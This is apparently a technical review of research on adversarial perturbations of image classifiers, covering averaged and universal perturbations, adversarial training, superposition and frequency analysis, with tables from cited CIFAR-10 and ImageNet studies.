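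To test whether the averaged perturbations still fool networks, the group kept only the sign of each value in a perturbation, gave all values the same size, and added the result to the photographs. The averages cut the mean accuracy of four networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. Perturbations computed on a single ResNet-50 cut the accuracy of the other three networks only to 63.3%. They reduced the ResNet-50's own accuracy to zero, while the averages reduced it to 13.0%. Averaging had removed the parts of the perturbations that fool only one network and kept the parts that fool many.

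### Hiding the true class and drawing another

Menn and colleagues describe two effects. In masking, the perturbation is a negative of features in the photograph and lowers their contrast. In generation, it adds features of another class. Masking dominates in untargeted attacks, and generation is easiest to see in targeted ones.

The form of the cross-entropy gradient may explain this. The gradient is a blend of pictures, one for each wrong class. In any network, each picture lowers the true class's score and raises a wrong class's score, but the closest wrong class can differ between networks. When gradients are averaged over many networks, the part that lowers the true class's score therefore adds up, while the part that raises the wrong classes' scores can partly cancel.

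A targeted attack specifies the wrong class in advance, but networks may still differ in the features they associate with that class. Menn and colleagues got clear results only for closely related ImageNet classes. When the target was "cock", a hen gained a larger, redder crest, and when the target was "tiger", a Siamese cat gained orange fur and stronger stripes. The averaged perturbations were inconclusive for distant pairs, such as a car and a snake. The evidence for generation is therefore a handful of chosen examples, while the evidence for masking includes a test with people.

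They also tested whether the part of the perturbation that covers the object causes most of the loss in accuracy. Perturbing only the object reduced the four networks' accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. Perturbing only the background reduced it to between 60.6% and 69.0%, although the background was the larger area. But the region inside an outline also contains fine, unrecognisable texture, so the test does not show that the recognisable shape fools the networks. Averaging over untrained networks would be another useful control. If outlines appeared there too, some of the picture would come from passing the photograph through the layers and not from anything the networks had learned.

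### CIFAR-10 and the missing cat

For CIFAR-10, Menn and colleagues used 66 networks to make the perturbations and four others to test them. They took the first ten test images of each class and made 100 noisy copies per network for most attacks. The iterative attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, close to the standard limit of 8/255.

The averages for a car and a bird had the shapes of the objects in the photographs, while the average for a dog showed mainly its face. The four judging networks named the photograph's class for 63% of the averages made with the iterative attack. They did so for 46% with CW and 21% with DeepFool, two attacks that look for small perturbations instead of using the full size allowed. For perturbations from a single network, the rate was 9% to 10%, which is what guessing would give. The group did not test people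 on CIFAR-10, and with only 66 networks they did not repeat the control without added noise. That control would be useful because the noise had a standard deviation of about 13 brightness levels for the iterative attack and CW, and 26 for DeepFool, which is more than the iterative attack could change any value.

Cats were an exception. In 2022, Menn and colleagues reported that the CIFAR-10 averages for cats had no contour they could easily make out, yet the judging networks still answered "cat". It would be tempting to conclude that the networks saw a cat where people could not. The group then gave the same four networks 100 images of pure random noise with the mean and variance of CIFAR-10:

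| Network | Answers "cat" | Answers "bird" |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-40 | 100% | 0% |
| DIA-ResNet-164 | 77% | 23% |
| PyramidNet-110 | 95% | 5% |
| ResNet-56 | 0% | 100% |

Three of the four networks usually answer "cat" when an image has nothing in it. Menn and colleagues call this a complementary class and suggest that cats and birds vary so much in shape and posture that networks use these labels for images they can't identify. The answer "cat" to a shapeless average is therefore poor evidence that the average contains a cat. ResNet-56's answers would be the most informative, since it labels noise "bird", but the report on the cat averages does not give them separately. A network that defaults to "cat" could also score 10% on single perturbations without recognising any of them, because "cat" is correct for a tenth of the images.

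For the other classes, the CIFAR-10 results support the modest claim that a perturbation that looks like static can contain part of a recognisable shape, too faint to see until many perturbations are combined. But the average shows what many networks have in common, and any one network may rely mostly on the parts that cancelled out. Averaging over copies for a single network does not remove that network's peculiarities, and Menn and colleagues found faint checkerboards in such averages.

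### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is one fixed change that makes a network misclassify a large share of all images. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, state the targeted version as an optimisation problem:

minimise over δ: E[ L(x + δ, t) ], with δ inside the budget,

where t is the target class and the expectation runs over images x. An ordinary targeted attack solves the same problem for one image at a time. To find a universal perturbation, PGD takes a batch of images, adds the current δ to all of them, averages the gradients and takes a step.

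Each step thus averages over photographs, whereas Menn and colleagues averaged over networks. The images in a batch belong to many classes, so the parts of the gradient that lower the true class point in different directions and tend to cancel, while the part that raises the target class remains. A universal perturbation should therefore add features of the target class rather than hide features of the true one. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) illustrates this with a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. A perturbation made for one scene weakened edges, such as those of windowsills, and also added patterns of the target scene. A universal perturbation could not erase details of scenes it had not been fitted to, and it added stronger target patterns instead.

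Standard CIFAR-10 networks are vulnerable to universal perturbations. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) trained a separate network to produce perturbations with 4% of the image's magnitude. These raised the error rate on held-out images to 66.6% for a VGG-19, 75.0% for a DenseNet and 85.1% for a ResNet-101, all of which had been at least 91% accurate. Perturbations made for one of these networks caused error rates of 51% to 68% on the others.

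Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, made a universal perturbation for each CIFAR-10 class, using 10,000 training images and two standard networks. With each perturbation at 5% of the average image's L2 norm, the networks classified more than 80% of images as its target class. By the usual measure, this is an L2 size of about 1.4, nearly three times the standard budget of 0.5. They wrote that the perturbations "seem to represent object shapes of each target class". They formed this impression from pictures they had stretched to full contrast, and they knew the target classes.

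Park and colleagues also printed universal perturbations for CIFAR-10, at an L2 budget of 1.0, and saw recognisable content in most of them. The optimisation sometimes failed for birds and cats, and those pictures showed nothing recognisable. The networks in Menn's experiment assigned random noise to the same two classes. This overlap fits the idea that networks have no compact pattern for either class, but nobody has tested that directly.

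Park and colleagues made two measurements, mainly on a ten-class version of ImageNet. First, they cut 64 random patches out of each universal perturbation and applied each patch separately. The patches that sent the most images to the target class were also the ones in which the class was easiest to identify, such as a patch showing a bird's head. Second, they shifted whole perturbations horizontally and vertically. An ordinary perturbation's effect fell to chance after a shift of more than eight pixels, while a universal perturbation kept part of its effect. They repeated the shifting test on CIFAR-10 but not the patch test, because the recognisable part of a CIFAR-10 perturbation seemed to fill most of the picture.

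### Recognisable patterns that networks learn little from

Park and colleagues tested whether universal perturbations are good training material by repeating Ilyas and colleagues' random-target retraining experiment. In that experiment, a new network learns from images whose labels match only their perturbations. Park and colleagues made one training set with ordinary perturbations and another with universal ones, using the same network design and budget. The new networks had the following accuracy on unaltered test images (guessing gives 10%).

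| Dataset and budget | Ordinary perturbations | Universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 1.0 | 64.3% | 23.3% |
| Ten-class ImageNet, L2 of 6.0 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Ten-class ImageNet, L-infinity of 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |

So the perturbations that look more like the target class taught the new networks much less about it. They also transferred worse. On ten-class ImageNet, ordinary perturbations sent more images to the target class on an independently trained network, and this held for every class. (Hayes and Danezis found substantial transfer, but they counted any wrong answer as a success.)

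One objection is that the universal training set lacks variety. If thousands of images labelled "bird" contain nearly the same faint pattern, a network can memorise the pattern without learning much about birds. Park and colleagues used more universal perturbations, and accuracy rose only marginally. On its own, this result is weak evidence against the objection, because universal perturbations for the same target look alike even from different starting points. They also tried to make the perturbations differ more, which had limited effect on accuracy.

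A more informative experiment varied the number of images that each perturbation had to work on. On ten-class ImageNet, the accuracy of the new network changed like this:

| Images per perturbation | Accuracy of the new network | Points above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 64.5 |
| 2 | 57.1% | 47.1 |
| 4 | 61.3% | 51.3 |
| 8 | 57.4% | 47.4 |
| 16 | 34.3% | 24.3 |
| 32 | 21.8% | 11.8 |
| 256 | 19.1% | 9.1 |

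Most of the loss in accuracy had occurred by the time perturbations were shared between 32 images, but the target class became obvious to the eye only from about 64. Perturbations in between were neither clearly recognisable nor good to learn from, so recognisable structure did not simply displace the useful signal. Sharing the budget between images does not explain the loss either. When Park and colleagues halved the budget of ordinary perturbations, accuracy was 76.6%, far above the 57.1% for perturbations shared between two images at the full budget.

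These results count against one explanation of the original retraining experiment, Menn and colleagues' proposal that new networks learn from mislabelled images partly because the perturbations contain features people can identify. If that were the main reason, the networks should have learned more from universal perturbations than from ordinary ones. The new networks must learn mostly from the faint, varied patterns in ordinary perturbations.

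Recognisable structure can also consist of non-robust features. Park and colleagues took a universal perturbation for "bird" from a standard ImageNet network and scaled it up in steps. The standard network's response grew with each step, but an adversarially trained network did not respond at any strength they tried. A faint bird's head that a person can see can therefore determine one network's output and have no effect on another network with the same task.

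People and networks can also interpret the same pattern differently. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) examined universal perturbations for CLIP, a family of networks trained to match images with captions. The untargeted ones looked to people like buildings mixed with nonsense lettering, but the networks associated them with unrelated things, such as cheese. These networks and their training differ greatly from a ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier, but the result is a reason not to infer what a network detects from what a person sees.

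*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) correlates the scores that networks give to images and to perturbations. It concludes that a universal perturbation contains the dominant features and that the photograph acts like noise added to it. The paper also shows that targeted universal perturbations can be computed without the original training data.

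### From noise to objects with shared adversarial training

Some universal perturbations of standard networks show nothing recognisable. Those that Mummadi and colleagues computed for an ordinary ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 resembled high-frequency noise. Their attack was untargeted and used sign steps, whereas Hirano and Takemoto used targeted attacks with an L2 budget, as did Park and colleagues for their CIFAR-10 pictures. Sign steps give weak and strong directions the same contrast, which may explain some of the difference in appearance. In Park and colleagues' L-infinity perturbations for ImageNet, the target class was still recognisable, but the rest of the picture was much busier.

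Mummadi and colleagues then trained the ResNet-20 to resist universal perturbations. Computing a new universal perturbation for every training step would be far too slow, so they split each batch into small groups and computed one perturbation per group, a method they call shared adversarial training. The method is the same as ordinary adversarial training when each group contains one image. Groups of 64 require the same amount of computation, but each perturbation has to work on many images at once, so it is closer to a universal one.

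They measured robustness as the smallest L-infinity size, in brightness levels out of 255, at which they could find a universal perturbation that raised the error rate to at least 75%. The table gives the results for the networks with groups of 64 whose perturbations they printed.

| Training budget (levels) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Smallest successful universal perturbation (levels) |
|---|---|---|
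| Standard training | 93.25% | 14.9 |
| 2 | 93.72% | 19.4 |
| 8 | 92.47% | 27.9 |
| 14 | 90.89% | 39.1 |
| 18 | 88.93% | 40.3 |
| 26 | 83.89% | 46.3 |

As the training budget grew, the universal perturbations became more structured and much easier to see, and at the larger budgets they resembled objects. In the printed example, the stronger ones completely hid the photograph of a cat, so a person could not have classified the result either.

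The pictures differ in both the network's training and the perturbation's size, because each shows the smallest perturbation that worked. The most object-like perturbation is about three times as large as the noise-like one from standard training, and nearly six times the usual budget of 8/255. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference in appearance, since in Helland and VanHoudnos's bird-to-ship comparison the standard network's image stayed noisy as the budget grew. To separate the two effects for universal perturbations, someone would have to draw them at equal size for both kinds of training.

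## Adversarial training and perturbations that resemble the target class

Shared adversarial training protects a network against perturbations that have to work on many images. Ordinary adversarial training instead computes a separate perturbation for every training image. As a side effect, when an attacker pushes a photograph of a bird towards "ship" on a network trained this way, the image can come to look like a ship to people. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019), cited by Helland and VanHoudnos, reports that adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks look to people like particular classes from the training data, while those for standard networks generally don't.

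### The objective and the training loop

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on unaltered images small. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues used, looks for weights that make the loss small after the worst change the budget allows:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y) ], with δ inside the budget.

The inner maximisation is an untargeted attack and the outer minimisation is ordinary training, so the loop alternates between them:

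1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Attack each image on the network as it currently stands, usually with a few PGD steps from a random start.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, still with the correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, discard the perturbations and take the next batch.

In this version of adversarial training, the network never trains on an unaltered image. Training is also slow because each attack step requires computing another gradient. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with two GPUs. Standard training took 1.2 hours, and adversarial training with seven attack steps took 9.1 hours.

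### Why weak features stop helping

A linear classifier shows how this objective changes the picture. Take two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a score w·x, the sum of the input values multiplied by their weights. The margin y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right. An attacker with an L-infinity budget ε does the most damage by moving every value by ε against the correct class, which costs ε|wᵢ| for each value. The worst-case margin is therefore

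y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights. Every unit of weight costs ε, however informative the value it multiplies.

Suppose an input value averages +μ in one class and −μ in the other. For each unit of weight, it adds μ to the average margin on ordinary images, but only μ − ε under an attack that shifts it by ε. At ε = 0.031, or 8/255, a value with μ = 0.02 contributes −0.011 under attack. Using it lowers the margin, so adversarial training drives its weight to zero. A value with μ = 0.2 still contributes 0.169, so it remains worth using.

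The effect grows with the number of weak values. For example, an image might have 3,072 values, of which 100 form a shape and have μ = 0.2, while the other 2,972 are weak, with μ = 0.02 and random signs. Each value has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 (far too much for a real image, but it keeps the arithmetic simple). The best standard classifier has weights proportional to μ. The best classifier under attack has weights proportional to μ − ε, or zero where that is negative.

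| | Best for ordinary images | Best under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight in the shape | 1 | 1 |
| Size of each weak weight | 0.1 | 0 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 98.9% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy after the worst change of 0.031 | 88.4% | 95.4% |

Ignoring the weak values lowers ordinary accuracy by about one point and raises accuracy under attack by seven. As in the earlier example of a sign step, the picture of the perturbation against the first classifier is 97% speckle. The second classifier's gradient is exactly zero at the weak values, so they stay mid-grey and only the shape appears.

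An L2 budget has a similar effect, though it sets no weight to zero. The attack reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₂, which penalises a huge weight on a faint value. In the earlier example with two input values and an L2 budget of 0.2, the best standard weights were 1 and 10. The weights that make the fewest errors under attack are about 1 and 0.54. With these weights, accuracy on ordinary inputs drops from 92% to 85%, accuracy under attack rises from 50% to 80%, and the perturbation falls mainly on the first value, where the classes differ most. Ilyas and colleagues showed that, for two Gaussian classes, adversarial training turns the decision boundary until it is nearly at right angles to the line between the class averages. An attack on such a classifier moves an image along that line, towards a typical member of the other class.

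### The same argument for a network

A network isn't linear, but over a short distance its loss is close to L(x, y) + δ·∇L(x, y). The worst δ in an L-infinity budget raises this by ε‖∇L‖₁. Helland and VanHoudnos use the approximation to rewrite the min-max objective, up to an extra weight on the second term, as

minimise over θ: E[ L(x, y) + ε‖∇L(x, y)‖₁ ].

The penalty is the same as in the linear case, except that the input gradient replaces the weights. It penalises the thousands of small gradient entries that fill a picture of the gradient's sign with speckle. They argue that recognisable perturbations need both terms. The first orients the decision boundary so that gradients point towards other classes, and the second smooths the loss so that an attack taking many small steps doesn't get stuck far from any realistic image.

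To test this, they trained eight networks with the same architecture, a variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. They then started from random noise and ran 2,048 targeted steps towards each class, with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

| Training method | What the images looked like to them |
|---|---|
| Standard | Mostly unrecognisable |
| Defensive distillation | More recognisable than standard, but rarely enough to name the class |
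| Penalty on the loss gradient | Class features, such as tyres, antler-like shapes and a ship's mast |
| Penalty on the gradients of all class scores | Scattered versions of those features |
| One-step adversarial training | Recognisable, with a striking dog |
| Seven-step adversarial training | Recognisable, with a striking deer and truck |
| TRADES, usual setting | Less recognisable than the two above |
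| TRADES, extreme setting | Unrecognisable |

Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, which makes the second network smoother but not resistant to strong attacks. TRADES trains on unaltered images and adds a penalty whenever an attack changes the network's output. With the penalty's weight set to 10,000 instead of the usual 6, the network classified every image as "ship". No perturbation can change that output, so the network is perfectly robust, but its gradients are close to zero and meaningless. This is the clearest result in the experiment because it shows that smoothness alone doesn't produce recognisable pictures.

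The other TRADES network is harder to reconcile with the idea that recognisability measures robustness. It was the most robust network scored, yet its images were less recognisable than those from plain adversarial training. Helland and VanHoudnos suggest that its penalty may need more careful tuning. They judged the pictures themselves, from one training run per method, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

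Perturbations against adversarially trained networks can also resemble the target class's training photographs in details that aren't part of the class itself. Attacks aimed at "horse" often produced a rider. Roughly 20% of the horses in the CIFAR-10 training set have one, and the adversarially trained network evidently still relied on the rider as a large, dependable cue.

The curvature of the loss surface may explain why the patterns build up over many steps. In the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) compare two CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s, one trained normally and one adversarially. Around an image, the standard network's loss curves sharply in a few directions, the ones adversarial attacks exploit, while the adversarially trained network's loss is much flatter. When the loss is flat, the gradient changes slowly and each PGD step reinforces the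 pattern from earlier steps, whereas sharp curvature soon changes the gradient's direction, so successive steps overlay different patterns. They also report that penalising curvature directly gives robustness comparable to adversarial training.

### Pictures made with very large budgets

Boychev (2023), in *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, measured the difference in appearance. He trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 under the same conditions, except that one received standard training and the other was trained on adversarial perturbations with an L2 budget of 0.5. He then used each network to generate 10,000 images by raising the score of a chosen class over 60 steps, with an L2 budget of 30.

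To compare the generated images with real ones he used the Fréchet Inception distance. This passes both sets of images through a separate, pretrained network and records a list of feature values for each image. It then compares the averages μ and covariances Σ of the two sets:

distance = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ ),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Identical distributions give zero.

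| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 93.2% | 85% |
| Accuracy under PGD, L2 of 0.5 | 0.36% | 64.6% |
| Distance of generated images from real ones | 152.29 | 88.25 |

The adversarially trained network's pictures were closer to real images, which scored 5.39, but still far from them. Elsewhere Boychev gives the standard network's accuracy as 92.7%. On a 150-class subset of ImageNet, with larger networks, the distances were 237.53 and 81.2.

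Some of the realism came from the starting images. Boychev drew each one from a normal distribution fitted to test photographs of the target class, so it already had the class's typical colours and a blurred version of its layout. This was true for both networks, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. Measuring the distance for the unmodified starting images would show how much realism each network added, and whether the standard network reduced it. The measure also compares whole collections of images, so it can't confirm that a picture made for "deer" shows a deer.

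Another of his tests depended less on the starting image. It altered unrelated images to match a network's internal response to a chosen photograph, as Ilyas and colleagues had done to build their robust dataset. The result showed visible features of the photograph with the adversarially trained network, but looked like noise with the standard one.

All of these pictures use perturbation budgets far larger than those in training. The table converts the budgets into the typical change per pixel value, out of 255 brightness levels.

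| Experiment | Budget in training | Typical change | Budget for the pictures | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boychev, CIFAR-10 | L2 of 0.5 | 2.3 levels | L2 of 30 | 138 levels |
| Goodwin and colleagues, Restricted ImageNet | L2 of 3 | 2.0 levels | L2 of about 500 | No effective limit |
| Helland and VanHoudnos, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity of 8/255 | At most 8 levels | None | No limit |

With a typical change of 138 levels, an attack can change the whole image. If the result looks like the target class, it shows that following the network's gradients over a long distance leads to recognisable features, a property researchers call perceptually aligned gradients. It doesn't show what the small perturbations used to measure robust accuracy look like.

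### What remains at small budgets

At 8/255, the lightest and darkest parts of a perturbation can differ by at most 16 of the 255 levels, about 6% of the range. That is too little contrast to draw a ship over a bird, and in Helland and VanHoudnos's bird-to-ship series the ship appears only as the budget grows. Within 8/255, the attack can tint a region or strengthen or weaken an edge. When shown alone with its contrast amplified, a perturbation from an adversarially trained network may have larger patches and fewer isolated specks than one from a standard network, but this doesn't mean a viewer could name the target class from it.

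Boychev's adversarially trained network still classified 64.6% of test images correctly under an L2 attack of 0.5, so in a random sample of photographs at this budget, most of the perturbations would not change the network's answer. Almost every attack on the standard network succeeds. A fair gallery of perturbations needs a label showing whether it includes failed attacks, because leaving them out selects the photographs that were already closest to another class.

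The linear example suggests that adversarial training removes the weak values from the perturbation, but the strong ones that remain may not form a complete object. If a network distinguishes ships from birds mainly by blue in the lower half of the image and a straight horizontal edge, a small attack toward "ship" will add a little blue and a faint edge. Both would be meaningful evidence for the class, but most people shown the perturbation alone would see a smudge.

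### One attack step, and how it can fail

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so researchers have tried using a single attack step instead of several. Goodwin and colleagues started each perturbation at a random point within an L2 limit of 1.0, took one step of 1.5 times that limit and scaled the result back to the allowed size. Training on CIFAR-10 took 2.9 hours with this method, compared with 9.1 hours with seven steps. The one-step network was more accurate than the seven-step network under weak attacks but less accurate under strong ones.

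Their pictures come from Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs grouped into broad classes. They perturbed an image of a turtle towards "crab" and one of a fish towards "insect". The images made with the standard network were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Those made with either adversarially trained network looked like the target class, though the images from the network trained on one-step attacks were perhaps slightly less distinct. The effect therefore doesn't require training against the optimal attack, as the one-step dog on CIFAR-10 also suggests.

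One-step training can break down abruptly, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under the one-step attack stays high while accuracy under PGD falls to almost nothing within a short stretch of training. The reason is that a single step tests the loss in only one place. These invented figures show the loss at increasing distances along the direction of the attack, with a budget of 8 levels:

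| Distance moved, in levels | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, healthy network | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Loss, collapsed network | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

In both networks the loss rises at first, so the one-step attack moves the full 8 levels. On the collapsed network, this step passes the peak and ends where the loss is 0.1. Training measures the loss only at that endpoint, so it does not penalize the peak. PGD moves two levels at a time and stops near the peak.

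After such a collapse, the gradient at the original image no longer predicts the loss at the edge of the budget, and gradients at neighbouring points disagree. The linear approximation behind the smoothing argument fails, and the network shows a form of gradient masking. Successive PGD steps would pull in different directions, so the perturbations would probably stop resembling the target class, though this is inferred from the mechanism rather than from published pictures. A random starting point makes collapse less likely, and stopping early limits the damage. Helland and VanHoudnos used both. Goodwin and colleagues evaluated each network at the point in training where it had performed best under attack, which for one-step training on CIFAR-10 was about halfway through, so pictures from networks chosen this way would not show a later collapse.

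A slower decline, called robust overfitting, also affects training with many attack steps. Accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then gradually falls. In *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024) report that a large CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 53.42% at its best to 48.22% at the end of training. Two pictures labelled "adversarially trained" may therefore come from networks at very different stages of training.

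### One pattern for a whole class

A different kind of picture supports the idea that adversarial training favours larger shapes. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, looked for a small set of pixels that makes a ResNet-50 report a given class whatever image they are pasted onto. They took the pixels from a fixed "canvas", such as a real photograph of the class, and searched for a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 at each position. The combined image is

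m · canvas + (1 − m) · other image,

and the search lowers the loss for the target class plus a penalty on the size of the mask. At the end they kept the highest-valued positions in the mask, usually 5% or 10% of the image. For standard networks, a pattern covering 5% of the image made other photographs register as the target class about 60% as often as real photographs of it did, averaged over classes.

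These patterns replace pixels instead of adding small changes to them, so they are not adversarial perturbations. Their colours come from the canvas, and the network determines only where the pixels are.

Zhao and colleagues compared four CIFAR-10 networks, using patterns of 10% of the image. Two were trained on the ordinary photographs, one in the standard way and one adversarially. The other two were trained in the standard way on datasets from Ilyas and colleagues, one meant to contain only robust features and the other only non-robust ones.

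| Training | Pattern found |
|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary images | Object shapes with scattered background pixels |
| Standard, non-robust dataset | Mostly scattered background pixels |
| Standard, robust dataset | Less background, but sometimes missing parts, such as the whole body of a deer |
| Adversarial, ordinary images | Simpler, more connected shapes with little background |

The non-robust row fits the retraining experiments. The labels in that dataset match only faint patterns spread across the image, and a search that can only copy pixels from an ordinary photograph cannot reproduce them. It finds scattered positions because there is no compact shape to find. The robust row needs more caution, because Crawford and colleagues found almost no robustness in a network trained on such a dataset. A network can evidently produce a tidy pattern in this test and still be fooled by nearly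 every attack.

### Reading a model's quality off its perturbations

Gowda and colleagues treat recognisable perturbations as evidence that their training method, CURE, is better than others. CURE takes a network that has had standard training and continues with adversarial training, but changes only the weights with the largest gradients at each update. They write that fooling the resulting networks takes "stronger and more semantically meaningful attacks" than fooling networks trained with other methods, but they cite only a single figure in support.

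The first half of the claim can be checked against their own accuracy tables. The figures below are for WideResNet-34-10, a large network, on CIFAR-10. TRADES is the method described above, and LAS-AT is a more recent method that learns how strong its training attacks should be.

| Method | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.73% | 56.82% | 52.95% |
| LAS-AT | 85.24% | 57.07% | 53.58% |
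| CURE | 87.05% | 58.28% | 52.10% |

CURE comes first on unaltered images and under PGD but last under AutoAttack, the strongest test. Another table in the paper gives 53.42% under AutoAttack for plain adversarial training, measured at its best point in training rather than at the end. On the smaller ResNet-18, CURE beats TRADES under AutoAttack, by 49.69% to 48.37%, though LAS-AT reaches 49.94%. The evidence supports the claim that CURE is a good compromise between ordinary and robust accuracy, but not that CURE networks generally take a stronger attack to fool.

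The drop from 58.28% to 52.10% also shows how pictures of perturbations could mislead. PGD fails on some images where AutoAttack succeeds, so a gallery of PGD perturbations may reflect the limits of that attack as much as the features of the network. Even if one network's perturbations reliably looked more meaningful, that wouldn't show it was more robust. In Helland and VanHoudnos's comparison, the most robust network had less recognisable images than two weaker ones. Supporting a ranking would require the same photographs and targets for every method, an attack that succeeds about equally often on each, and viewers who don't know which method produced each picture.

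### Superposition as another explanation

On the linear account, a standard network's perturbations look noisy because the network uses many weak features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that the noise comes from how networks store features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activities and letting the directions overlap. This works well when only a few features are active at once, because they then interfere little with each other.

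An attacker can make the interference large. If the target feature overlaps with feature i by an amount cᵢ, and the attacker activates each of those features by a small amount dᵢ, the target feature appears to change by

Σ cᵢ·dᵢ, summed over all the overlapping features.

Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 20 units, each as a direction of length one. The typical overlap between two features must then be at least 0.2. If an attacker changes the other 99 features by 0.01 each, with the signs chosen to match the overlaps, the target feature appears to move by about 0.2. A change of the same L2 size to the target feature itself would move it by only 0.1.

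The 99 features needn't be related to each other or to the target. They might be patches of fur, window edges and bits of sky, each at very low contrast, and their sum would look like noise even though the network uses every one of them. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this is why perturbations look like unstructured, high-frequency noise, a description that can be tested by measuring frequency content. They add that it would explain why networks can learn from mislabelled adversarial examples, since the interfering features are useful.

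They tested the link to robustness, though not the appearance, in a toy model with the dimensions used above. It compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The rarer each feature is in the data, the more features the model packs into the same units. They trained 30 such models with features of varying rarity and attacked each with an L2 budget of 10% of the average input size. Vulnerability rose with the amount of superposition, apart from one dip where features settle into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training worked the other way round: the models stored fewer features per unit, and in the pair of models they compared in detail, the standard one had twice as much average interference. Some adversarially trained models were nonetheless more robust than their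 amount of superposition would predict, so the amount can't be the whole story.

The evidence from real networks comes from ImageNet, not CIFAR-10. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of ResNet-18s trained with L2 perturbation budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. A sparse autoencoder is a network that reconstructs each activation pattern from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of features. With the same number of entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. Attacks also activated more dictionary features. In the last stage, the average number of active features rose from 126 on ordinary images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under a one-step attack.

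Both findings have other possible explanations. The linear argument already predicts that adversarial training makes a network drop weak features. A network with fewer features needs less superposition, so lower superposition could result from robustness rather than cause it. The extra features under attack may appear because an autoencoder fitted to ordinary images describes unusual activity patterns inefficiently. One-step attacks also often fool standard networks, but they barely raised the feature count in the last stage, so the increase under PGD may reflect how far it pushes the activities beyond the point where the answer changes.

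Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't change superposition directly in a real network, so they can't measure how much of the network's vulnerability superposition causes. The explanation of the noise has been tested even less, because the toy model's inputs are lists of abstract features with no appearance. A direct test would break down a CIFAR-10 perturbation into the features it activates, draw each one separately, and check whether the speckled picture is a sum of recognisable parts.

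## Frequency measurements of noise-like perturbations

Gorton and Lewis are among many who describe perturbations as high-frequency noise. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) summarises a popular explanation of adversarial examples that fits this description. According to this explanation, people classify images mostly by their coarse, low-frequency content, while networks also use fine detail that people can't see, and attacks exploit the difference. Measurements on CIFAR-10 only partly support this. Perturbations for standard networks contain nearly all frequencies, high and low, in similar amounts, and the low frequencies also cause errors.

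### Images as sums of waves

The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites one colour channel of a 32 by 32 image as a sum of 1,024 waves, each a pattern of light and dark stripes. The coefficient of the wave with u cycles across the image and v cycles down it is

F(u, v) = Σ x(m, n) · e^(−2πi(um + vn)/32), summed over all pixels (m, n).

Each coefficient is a complex number. Its size, called the amplitude, is the strength of the wave, and its angle, called the phase, sets the position of the stripes. The squared amplitudes add up to the sum of the squared pixel values (times a constant), so each wave accounts for a share of that sum, which is called the image's energy. Plots of the spectrum usually show only the amplitudes, with the average brightness in the centre and the finest waves in the corners.

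The table shows where the energy lies in three simple pictures, each with an average of zero, as if it were a perturbation. (For noise, this is true only on average.)

| Picture | Spectrum | Energy within radius 8 of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth gradient from dark on the left to light on the right | A horizontal line, brightest next to the centre | 95% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | One point, in a corner | 0% |
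| White noise | Even speckle everywhere | About 19% |

The gradient has some energy at higher frequencies because the transform treats the image as repeating, which creates a sharp jump from the light edge back to the dark one. White noise spreads its energy evenly over all 1,024 coefficients, and only 197 of them lie within radius 8, so about 80% of its energy lies outside that radius. A perturbation with 80% of its energy there is therefore no more concentrated at high frequencies than white noise is.

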